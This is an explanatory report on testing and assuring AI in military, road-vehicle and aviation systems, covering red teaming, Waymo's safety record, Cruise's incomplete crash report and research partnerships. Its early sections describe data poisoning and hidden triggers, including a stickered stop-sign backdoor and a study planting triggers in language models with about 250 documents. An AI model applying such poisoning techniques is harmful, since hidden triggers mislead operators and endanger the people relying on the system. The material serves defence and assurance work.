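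Testers can start by listing what an enemy could plausibly see, know and gain access to. An enemy who can only watch from a distance might use decoys or jam the sensors. One who has captured a copy of the system can study it and design a disturbance to fool it. An enemy with access to a supplier might alter the training data. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse all reasonable routes of attack, including the development environment and the data supply. A red team, whose members play the enemy, can then attack the system. The testers record how far its performance falls, whether the operator notices and whether it fails safely.

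The 3/p rule assumes random trials, so it does not apply to a red team's results. If 300 attempts at deception all fail, this does not show that fewer than 1% of real attempts will succeed, because the enemy will choose the method and may think of one that the team missed. A useful red-team report therefore states how much time, knowledge and access the team had. A week of attacks by people who know the system's design is a harder test than a month of attacks by people without that knowledge.

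Enemies also learn after a system enters service. Suppose an enemy changes its decoys every four weeks. The developers need a week to collect new images, a week to retrain the model and four weeks to repeat the tests, so each update arrives two weeks after the decoys have changed again. If they cut the tests to one week, the update arrives a week before the next change. Such changes are the strongest reason to approve updates quickly, but they also create a strong temptation to skip tests of old behaviour. Automated tests can reduce some of the time pressure, and the directive calls for them whenever feasible.

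Data poisoning is harder to detect because the damage occurs before testing begins. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns a hidden error. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a network that recognised ordinary road signs well but misread stop signs with a small sticker on them. A test set without stickered signs, however large, would not reveal the problem.

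Checking training data by hand gives limited protection against poisoning. If 100 of 100,000 training images are poisoned, a reviewer who examines 1,000 at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them. But if 1% of all labels are wrong through carelessness, the sample will also contain about ten of these errors, and the reviewer may take a poisoned image for one more.

Controls on the data are therefore essential. JSP 936 requires teams to record the data's origin from the point of collection and to control versions so that nobody can change the data unnoticed. Verification data from a separate source are less likely to contain the same tampering. Developers can also retrain the model without a doubtful source and check whether its behaviour changes. None of these measures proves that a finished model has no hidden trigger, which is another reason to limit what the model can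 do on its own.

### When general-purpose models enter military systems

General-purpose models make these problems harder because much of their training text comes from the internet, where anyone can publish. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were small by current standards, but the result suggests that a larger training set does not necessarily make poisoning harder.

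JSP 936 requires teams to assure and document the origin of all data used to train and test an AI system. A ministry that buys a commercial language model can hardly do this for the billions of web pages behind it. A supplier that builds on such third-party software must give a compelling argument that the software has not undermined confidence in the product. The team would probably have to adapt the requirement, accept the added risk and rely more on tests of the finished system.

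A language model accepts almost any request, unlike a runway detector, which has one task and a stated domain, so those tests need to cover a specific use rather than the whole model. Under JSP 936, teams rate each use separately. If a model summarises maintenance reports, for example, testers can give it 300 representative reports that each mention a serious fault and check that every summary includes it. If they all do, the model probably omits such faults less than 1% of the time. The result would not show whether the same model can plan a supply route.

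The ministry also warns that plausible but false answers can lead people to make bad decisions. Teams must therefore label documents they produce with AI, and should identify other sources that an operator can check. These protections are modest, since an operator under pressure may not check the other sources.

Suppliers create a further difficulty because they can change a model or restrict its use. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign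 that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Human Rights Watch campaigns for restrictions, and its inference rests on a contract dispute rather than on evidence about how the Pentagon tests weapons.

The dispute matters for assurance because if a supplier has tested a model only for office work, its evidence does not cover targeting, whether or not the targeting is lawful. A department that insists on deciding how the model is used must therefore produce the missing evidence itself.

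NSPM-11 also calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring also includes material modification among the restricted actions. These restrictions help testers, because test results stay valid for longer if the supplier cannot replace the model without approval. But the approval process may also delay the repair of a dangerous fault.

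Pentagon Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and a general-purpose model can influence an attack without counting as part of one. Suppose a model recommends targets, an officer approves them and a guided missile strikes them. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, so no senior review is needed. If the officer reviews 80 targets an hour, each one gets 45 seconds. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and the officer catches half of those, the officer still approves two wrong targets an hour.

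*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. This would require new definitions and regulations, and officials would have to decide where the chain begins. It would also let testers examine the model, the officer and the missile together, and measure how many wrong targets the officer catches.

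## How driverless road vehicles are approved and monitored in service

No federal official has to approve the software that drives an American robotaxi, although Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before the armed forces use them. The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and the regulator acts if it proves unsafe. In most other large car markets, an authority must examine the safety evidence before the vehicle enters service. Under both systems, most knowledge of rare failures comes from cars already carrying passengers.

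### Three routes to the road

| | United States | UN Regulation 185 | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before use | The manufacturer, though some states also require a permit | A national approval authority | The government, which also licenses operators of cars with no responsible user on board |
| Required standard of driving | No federal standard | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | At least that of a careful and competent human driver |
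| Main remedy after a failure | A recall, or a restriction by a state | Withdrawal of the approval | Suspension or withdrawal of the authorisation |
| Position in December 2026 | In use | Not yet in force | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for late 2027 |

US federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and tyres. In June 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA noted that the standard does not cover whether a car brakes when traffic calls for it. A car could therefore meet the brake standard and still fail to brake for a pedestrian.

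NHTSA finds such failures after they occur. Companies must report certain crashes to the agency, which can investigate and seek a recall. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company Avride after reviewing crash reports and video from Texas. In June 2026, it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. It is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that if the United States adopts safety cases without independent review, they could become "a documentation exercise".

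The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two versions of its new rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, because countries belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a treaty that includes the United States, and each country decides how to put it into national law. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), while CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, expected late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because member countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations treaty notice, 2026). It takes effect at the end of that period unless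 more than a fifth of them object.

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system (its organisation for finding and controlling risks), present a safety case, show that its simulators are credible, and monitor its cars in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft set no numerical performance requirements. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, from the vehicle-rules index GlobalAutoRegs. This suits a technology that varies so much between companies, but it leaves much to each authority's judgement. In October a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs identified requirements that had no matching provision for assessing them.

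Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised vehicle to have a company that answers for how it drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. Inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes rather than to assign blame. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act's standard is a careful and competent driver, whose crash rate nobody has yet measured. This is stricter than the standard of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

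### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of a developer

None of the three routes specifies in detail how a developer should build the safety argument, but two voluntary standards help with this. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle and everything its safety depends on, including maintenance, remote staff and the people who clean the sensors. It lists many items that developers tend to forget, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then checks the case. The standard sets no pass mark or minimum mileage.

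ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI inside the vehicle. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough, such as when low sun blinds a camera. The developer has to derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify and check its data, analyse how its errors could cause harm, test it, write an assurance argument for it, and keep checking it in operation. Much of this resembles the University of York's AMLAS method.

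For roadworks, a team following UL 4600 should ask what the car does when cones close a lane or a police officer waves it through a red light. If the team also follows ISO/PAS 8800, it should ask whether the training data include enough examples of cones at night, cones knocked over and cones half hidden by a lorry. Neither standard sets a limit, so a developer could answer these questions conscientiously and still choose one that is too lenient.

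### An indicator and its trigger

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) recommends attaching them to individual claims to test the underlying assumptions. For example, a count of hard braking becomes an indicator when the safety case claims that hard braking happens fewer than a stated number of times per million miles, and somebody has to act if it happens more often.

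Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives a million miles a week and, under its safety case, its cars should enter a closed lane no more than twice per million miles on average. Even if the fleet meets that limit, some weeks will have three or four entries by chance. Seven entries in a week would be a reasonable trigger for keeping the cars off roads with closures until engineers understand the cause. At exactly the permitted rate, seven or more would occur in about 0.45% of weeks, so the trigger would produce roughly one false alarm every four years.

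That trigger is slow to detect moderate changes. If the true rate triples to six a week, the fleet has a 39% chance of setting it off in any week, so the average wait is about two and a half weeks. A second trigger, set at 16 entries in four weeks, would help. The fleet would have less than a 1% chance of setting it off in any four-week period at the permitted rate, and a 53% chance if the rate had doubled.

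Severe events can justify action without waiting for more data. If the cars hit a road worker less than once in 100 million miles, as claimed in the safety case, the chance of even one such collision in a given week is at most 1%. A single collision is therefore strong evidence against the claim, and the cars should stop driving near roadworks if one occurs.

A car that does not detect a road closure will not record entering it, so to count entries the operator also needs reports from police, road crews and passengers, and records of where the closures were. If these sources reveal only half of the entries, a trigger set at seven will not be reached until about fourteen have occurred.

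Indicators based on near misses give earlier warning because near misses are more common than crashes. The European Commission tested two of them on a data set of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. But normal driving is far more common than crashes, so most of the alarms from such an indicator would still be false, and it is better suited to watching trends across a fleet than to judging one car.

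### From an alarm to a corrected model

An alarm starts a series of steps, each of which can go wrong:

1. **Report the incident.** The UN draft had separate levels of reporting: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on trends. Consumer Reports wants American reports to say whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a fallback started and whether remote staff were helping. It also wants the miles driven, since ten crashes mean something different in one million miles than in ten million.
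2. **Check for data drift.** Engineers compare recent sensor data with the training data. If 1% of training scenes contained roadworks and 130 of 10,000 recent scenes do, chance is an unlikely explanation.
3. **Find the root cause.** Engineers replay the recording and change one thing at a time. The car may have missed the cones, relied on an old map, or seen the cones and planned a path between them.
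4. **Correct the fault.** Retraining on more images of cones helps only in the first of those cases.
5. **Run regression tests.** The team repeats the old tests to find out whether the correction has broken anything.
6. **Get the changed version approved and release it.** Cautious developers update a few cars first and watch the same indicator.

Drift is easy to detect, but it is hard to tell whether it matters. With a million recent scenes, a rise from 1% to 1.03% would be as statistically convincing as the rise to 1.3% in the smaller sample, and almost certainly harmless. An undetected decline in performance is more dangerous. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that a model can get worse while ordinary computer measurements, such as memory use, stay normal. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of recent scenes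 and measure the model's errors on them.

The root causes of failures may become harder to find because some newer cars use one AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering. There may then be no separate list of detected objects, such as cones, to inspect. Japan raised this problem, along with the difficulty of reproducing a failure, in a paper to the UN drafting group in October.

In regression testing, the team has to weigh new failures against old ones. For example, the correction might eliminate the two lane entries per million miles but make the cars stop suddenly for stray cones 20 times per million miles. If one in 20 lane entries would have led to a crash, and one in 50 sudden stops causes a rear-end collision, the update prevents 0.1 crashes per million miles and causes 0.4. The update might still be worthwhile if the prevented crashes would have killed road workers,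 but the team has to make that judgement openly.

Releasing an update to a small share of the fleet first gives less protection than it seems to. If 5% of the hypothetical fleet receives the update, those cars drive 50,000 miles in a week and would be expected to enter a closed lane 0.1 times at the permitted rate. Even if they entered closed lanes at ten times that rate, there would be only a 63% chance of seeing at least one entry that week.

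Whether a software change needs re-approval depends on the country. In the United States, a company can change its software without federal permission, though it must file a recall if the change corrects a safety defect. Under the UN's separate rules on software updates, the manufacturer must work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and go back to the authority if it does. Almost any retraining of a large neural network could have such an effect. In October, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI instead of re-approving each model update. This would avoid delaying corrections, but authorities would then rely on evidence about the process instead of the product.

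Some companies do parts of this loop thoroughly. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW's monitoring of its customers' cars can include a round-the-clock team that analyses every manoeuvre in which a car brings itself to a safe stop. Connecting the parts is less common. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of AI in operation from many fields and found that methods often detect or document a problem but rarely connect it to the model's history, a responsible person and the evidence of compliance.

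### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the largest public record. Its own researchers analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…*).

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method in a journal in 2025, when the total was 56.7 million miles. They used the reports that Waymo must send to NHTSA to count crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. For the human baseline, they used police crash records and official mileage figures from the same areas, limited to ordinary passenger vehicles on non-freeway streets. They then made two adjustments.

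The first adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average rate is then 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same mix of driving would average 4.8. A Waymo rate of 0.86 would be 82% lower than this adjusted baseline, but only 69% lower than the unadjusted average. The adjustment is fair because Waymo should be compared with people driving in the same places.

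The second adjustment allows for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, people never report to the police. Without it, an 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Neither adjustment can fully explain Waymo's advantage, and nor can chance. At the rates in the example, 270 million miles would include about 230 crashes for Waymo and 1,300 for human drivers, so random variation would change the 82% by only two or three percentage points.

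The choice of the average driver as the baseline is more debatable, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the British and UN rules refer to a careful one. If a careful driver has 40% fewer injury crashes than average, Waymo's reduction falls to 70%, which would still be a good result.

Outsiders can check part of the crash analysis, because NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the human baseline. Waymo's researchers worked on both analyses, but the second study's different data source makes a large error in the first less likely.

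### What the miles show about deaths

NHTSA estimates that the US had about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. At least two fatal crashes involved Waymo cars by the end of 2025, and in both another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind. If the total were still two, the data would be consistent with a Waymo rate anywhere from about a twelfth of the human rate to two and a half times it. The comparison is slightly biased against Waymo, because a fatal collision between two cars would count against either of them but adds only one death to the national total.

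Serious injuries give a better indication of the risk of death. In Waymo's analysis of 127 million miles, through September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. A car that avoids so many serious crashes is unlikely to be as deadly as a human driver. But this assumes that its remaining crashes are similar in kind to those of human drivers. A car that drives at speed into a closed lane full of road workers could kill several people, and the earlier injury figures would not have revealed that risk.

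### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, published by The Machine Record, a site that compiles AI incidents, three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. The DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

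Eight days later, Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One recall was for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for vehicles failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem.

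Waymo had dealt with a very similar problem in June. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes cars that drove past ramp closures into construction sites. An assessor should ask whether the June correction missed one of the causes or a later version undid it, because each would reveal a different weakness in the process for finding and correcting faults. Similarly, in late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo then issued a recall.

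The ban is compatible with the 82% figure. The injury figures don't include the freeway incidents because nobody was hurt in them, and a baseline from city streets is of little use for judging freeways. An indicator for lane entries would have counted every entry that somebody noticed. The episode supports monitoring specific claims as well as overall harm. It also shows that a regulator can restrict one part of the operational design domain while the cars continue to work on city streets.

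### What Cruise left out

This kind of oversight depends on regulators being told what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most collisions, but here it made her injuries worse.

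Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. In meetings with officials, staff tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not describe what it showed. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging at the time. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month, and in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

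Engineers corrected the software fault. The false report did more damage, because an authority that relies on a company's own account has little other evidence once it stops believing that account. Britain's new offences address this problem directly. The UN rules also address it, more simply, by requiring the car to record the relevant data in a form that the authority can read.

### What aviation and railways can use

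Airlines in many countries already have to report serious occurrences, and authorities can order changes to a whole fleet. Monitoring of driverless road vehicles also links each incident to a particular claim, and from there to the training data. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) found that guidance for AI systems in service remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

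Operators of smaller fleets will gather evidence more slowly. Fifty trains running 15 hours a day accumulate about 270,000 hours in a year. The hypothetical robotaxi fleet, at 25 miles per hour, accumulates as many in seven weeks. A railway would have to pool its data with other railways and choose indicators it can measure every day, such as the distance at which the detector first reports each person near the track. If the average fell from 600 metres to 500 over a winter, engineers would know that detection had worsened without waiting for a collision.

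Frequent updates are the hardest part for aviation and rail to copy, because their authorities approve a particular version and a developer who retrains a network must produce much of the evidence again. If the assessment takes six months and the developer retrains every month, there will be five newer versions by the time the first is approved. Approving updates faster would mean accepting less evidence for each, in industries that tolerate far fewer failures than road transport does.

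Restricting how a system operates is quicker than retraining it, and usually requires less new evidence because the software stays the same. California kept Waymo's cars off freeways without waiting for a corrected model. A railway whose detector was losing range in fog could immediately lower the speed limit on foggy days, accepting slower trains until the retrained version went through the next yearly approval.

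## How universities and industry develop the methods together

Many of the methods described so far came out of joint work between universities and the organisations that needed them. One example is Reluplex, an algorithm that Stanford researchers developed for proving properties of neural networks. The ACAS Xu project provided a real task, a table of correct advice to compare the networks with, and engineers who knew what an aircraft should do when an intruder is close ahead. Without the project, the researchers might have tried Reluplex only on toy problems.

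A university usually brings methods, doctoral students and some independence, since it doesn't lose sales when a system fails its assessment. A company or an armed force brings real requirements, data, test sites and engineers who can build a method into a product. The partners' interests also differ, since researchers need to publish and a company may want to keep its failures confidential.

### AMLAS, from York to a military notice

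Tim Kelly and John McDermid did much of the early research on structured safety arguments at the University of York in the 1990s. The university says it started the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in January 2018 with £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation and £2 million of its own. The Foundation is a charity that owns Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and certifies ships.

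The programme funded 26 demonstrator projects, in which partners tried out assurance methods on systems from their own fields. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* puts the total investment at over £5.5 million. That averages about £210,000 per project, perhaps enough for two researchers for a year. By the end of 2023 the programme had also published 169 papers and trained more than 1,000 people, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The training covered machine learning and autonomous systems in general, so the number trained is not a count of AMLAS users.

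The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million successor, now continues the work. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a single grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. If that grant covers both phases, the £12 million and £10 million totals must include substantial funding from York or other partners.

In 2020, York researchers tried parts of AMLAS with Lydia Gauerhof of the car-parts maker Bosch, in a safety argument for detecting pedestrians at crossings. The York team published version 1 of AMLAS in February 2021. Borg and colleagues, the Swedish team behind the SMIRK braking system, then used the whole method and believed they were the first to do so independently of the York team.

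The SMIRK team found that much of the difficulty lay in details that AMLAS leaves to the developer, such as the formula for ranking candidate models. If one model missed 3% of pedestrians and braked needlessly once a month, while another missed 2% and braked needlessly once a week, whoever wrote the formula would decide which ranked higher. Borg and colleagues therefore advise the whole project team to agree on it. They also found that engineers needed training to interpret the scores of object detectors.

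AMLAS took more than four years to reach military aviation guidance. In February 2024, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) named no AI-specific method and told developers to follow existing principles until suitable standards appeared. In October 2025, the Authority listed AMLAS among four sources of guidance "available for consideration", so its use is optional. Neither notice names an aircraft for which anyone has used AMLAS. A draft British standard for AI in healthcare, BS 30440, also refers to AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data*.

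York is still extending its method. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to programs that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as a running example. The six stages fit these programs less neatly, because the reward developers choose in the learning stage affects which situations the program explores, and so which data it learns from. The next step is a trial on a physical robot.

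### Use is not proof of safety

A listing in official guidance shows that an authority considers a method sensible, but not that systems built with it have fewer accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins from York conclude that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". Habli and Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS, a method that produces safety cases.

Testing directly whether AMLAS reduces dangerous failures would be very slow. If ordinary development leaves one dangerous failure per 100,000 operating hours and AMLAS halves that rate, researchers would need to see about 70 failures across two fleets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take roughly 4.5 million operating hours per fleet, or about 17 years with 50 trains in each fleet running 15 hours a day. No company would keep using one method for that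 long once it suspected the other was safer.

Habli and colleagues instead propose smaller studies in which researchers would watch engineers at work and compare rival explanations of what a safety case does for them. One explanation is that writing the argument improves engineers' understanding of their system. If so, a team that writes its own case should find more hazards than a team that uses software to generate most of it. Researchers can count the hazards found within a single project, although they would still have to show that finding more of them leads to fewer accidents.

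### Other partnerships

The partnerships below differ mainly in who pays and who chooses the problem.

| Programme | Dates and money | A problem from a partner | Furthest use described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| York's Assuring Autonomy programme | 2018 to 2023, £12 million | A safety case for detecting pedestrians | Full trial in a simulator, and a place in military guidance |
| DEEL, France and Quebec | Since 2018, €30 million for the first phase | Finding railway signals in camera images | Trial on exploratory data |
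| Confiance.ai, France | 2021 to 2024, €45 million | Checking welds on car frames | Trial within a carmaker's engineering process |
| Assured Autonomy, United States | From 2018 | Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line | Tests on an experimental system |
| Thales and the University of Cincinnati | Joint workspace since April 2026 | AI for air mobility | No result yet |

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) puts researchers and company engineers in the same building. Its first phase had 27 partners, 15 of them from industry, and produced eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners, according to IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse research institute that helps run it. A second, four-year phase began in January 2024.

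A DEEL group working on certification brought together engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and the French defence procurement agency, among others. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), the group reduced the problem to seven challenges, including how to specify the task, how to show that data are representative and how to estimate the probability of failure. The mix of industries helped because each had its own software standard and had met the same difficulties separately.

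The railway signals show what the arrangement can produce. An automated train on a line with conventional signals has to find them in camera images, and the box that a detector draws around a signal may cut part of it off. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, who worked at SNCF, Thales and research institutes, corrected the boxes with conformal prediction. In a simplified form, the method works like this:

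1. People mark the true position of the signal in 99 images that the detector has not trained on.
2. For each image, engineers measure how many pixels they would have to add to each side of the detector's box to enclose the whole signal.
3. They sort the 99 margins and take the 90th smallest, say 6 pixels.
4. In service, the system adds 6 pixels to each side of every box.

If the next image comes from the same mix of conditions, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so 6 pixels will be enough with a probability of at least 90%. This holds regardless of how the network works internally, which makes the method attractive for a component whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

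The 90% is an average, though. If a tenth of the images come from night runs, the boxes could enclose 95% of signals by day and only 45% by night. Enlarging the boxes also doesn't help when the detector misses a signal altogether. Andéol and colleagues call their data exploratory and their work a first step. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a follow-up that credits DEEL's support, adds a related method that can limit an average error, such as the share of a signal left outside its box.

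Confiance.ai was more of an engineering programme. Its 13 founding members, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the shipbuilder Naval Group, wanted tools they could all use. Renault already had an AI system for checking welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to rely on it, especially for critical welds. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), the partners used the programme's tools to evaluate the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring. This was the first end-to-end trial of the method.

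The gas company Air Liquide used Confiance.ai's methods to count bottles in rain, in snow and at night. It first removed droplets and snowflakes from the images, and reached a precision above 98%. If precision has its technical meaning here, that figure doesn't account for bottles the system missed. A miscount does little harm at Air Liquide, but before using this approach on a railway, engineers would have to show that the cleaning program never removes a distant person along with the snow.

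Thales used the methods to evaluate a detector for aerial images, which IRT SystemX describes as initial steps before industrial use. None of the three examples is a safety-critical system in service. The European Trustworthy AI Association now looks after the tools. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* describes a 48-month project to extend the work to generative AI and to systems that combine learning with written rules.

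DARPA, the US defence research agency, had several teams work on shared problems in its Assured Autonomy programme. Boeing supplied TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues, some of them at Boeing, varied the time of day, the clouds and the starting position in a flight simulator, and found conditions in which the aircraft left the runway. They traced several causes and removed some of the failures by retraining the network. A team at Collins Aerospace instead left the faulty network unchanged and added monitors and a fallback based on the ASTM F3269 standard, which kept the simulated aircraft safe when the network failed. Because both teams worked on the same problem, engineers can compare the two remedies directly.

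Thales has more than 800 AI experts, according to Thales' *Trustworthy AI* (2026), but it also works with universities. University of Cincinnati's *UC celebrates partnership with Thales* (2026) describes a new joint workspace for research on AI and air mobility. One link between the two is Nick Ernest, an engineering graduate of the university and now chief architect at Thales Avionics, who is quoted in University of Cincinnati's *UC expands partnership with Thales for AI research* (2026). Ernest developed ALPHA, a program that beat a retired US Air Force colonel in simulated air combat in October 2015, and Thales later bought Ernest's company. ALPHA uses rules such as "if the enemy is close and fast, turn hard", which a search program gradually improves. An assessor can read these rules, unlike the weights of a neural network, but reading them does not show that they are right.

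### How research enters a standard

A method becomes much more useful to a developer once a standard accepts it. EUROCAE has around 5,000 experts in about 50 working groups, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its AI group, WG-114, works jointly with SAE International and has contributors from companies, authorities and universities.

Research results enter the standard mainly through people who work on both. Some members of the DEEL group also sat on WG-114, including Christophe Gabreau of Airbus. Darren Cofer, who worked on the Collins safety layer for TaxiNet, is also a WG-114 member and discusses formal methods in the coming standard in EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025). The DEEL group limited itself to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and the standard's first edition has the same limit. The two groups may have chosen this limit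 independently, since models that don't keep learning in service are the obvious place to start.

Members draft text in subgroups, then others vote and comment on it. EUROCAE and SAE International report that SAE's first ballot on the draft standard closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee must address those comments before a second ballot, and EUROCAE holds its own public consultation. An idea that works in one company's product can fail at this stage because another company's engineers cannot apply it.

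Manufacturers hold most of the leading posts in EUROCAE's *WG-114*. Its chairs come from Airbus and Thales, its secretary from the equipment maker Simmonds Precision, and its document editor from AVSI, the aerospace research cooperative. The committee has been fairly cautious so far, even though it is led by companies that want to sell learned components and could write lenient rules. Its 2025 draft stops at level C, although manufacturers would presumably like to sell at the higher levels one day. EASA and the FAA can still decline to recognise the result. University researchers can comment too, but unlike large manufacturers, few universities can release someone for years of committee meetings.

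### Secret data and interested funders

Partners often keep their data secret, so outsiders can check the method but not the result. For example, anyone can run the six of DEEL's eight libraries that are open source, but outsiders cannot repeat a test on a partner's private images. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle with military data, because a researcher without security clearance may not even learn which conditions made a system fail.

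The partners handle access in two main ways. DEEL has researchers work next to the engineers, which improves the research but doesn't let anyone else replicate it. The SMIRK team published everything, which it could do because all its images came from a simulator. However, the team found that simulated data are a particularly weak test of whether a detector ignores objects that are not pedestrians, since a simulator contains only the objects somebody put there. As a compromise, a measurement laboratory could hold a company's secret test set and publish only the scores.

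Many funders also have a stake in what the research finds. Airbus and Thales will need approval for products that use these methods. Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian company DNV sell certification. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* describes a project with the University of York on autonomous ships that supports two doctoral students. The university says that industrial and philanthropic partners provided £24.5 million of the £35 million for its centre for research on safe autonomy, and that the rest came from public funds.

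Programmes reply that they publish their work and invite authorities to examine it. An EASA specialist reviewed the DEEL paper, for example. York's researchers have also criticised their own field. A subtler risk is that funders influence which questions researchers study. Habli and colleagues list lack of funding among the reasons so few people have tested whether safety cases work. A company that needs a safety case next year has much more reason to pay for a better way to write one than for a study that might show safety cases are a waste of money.

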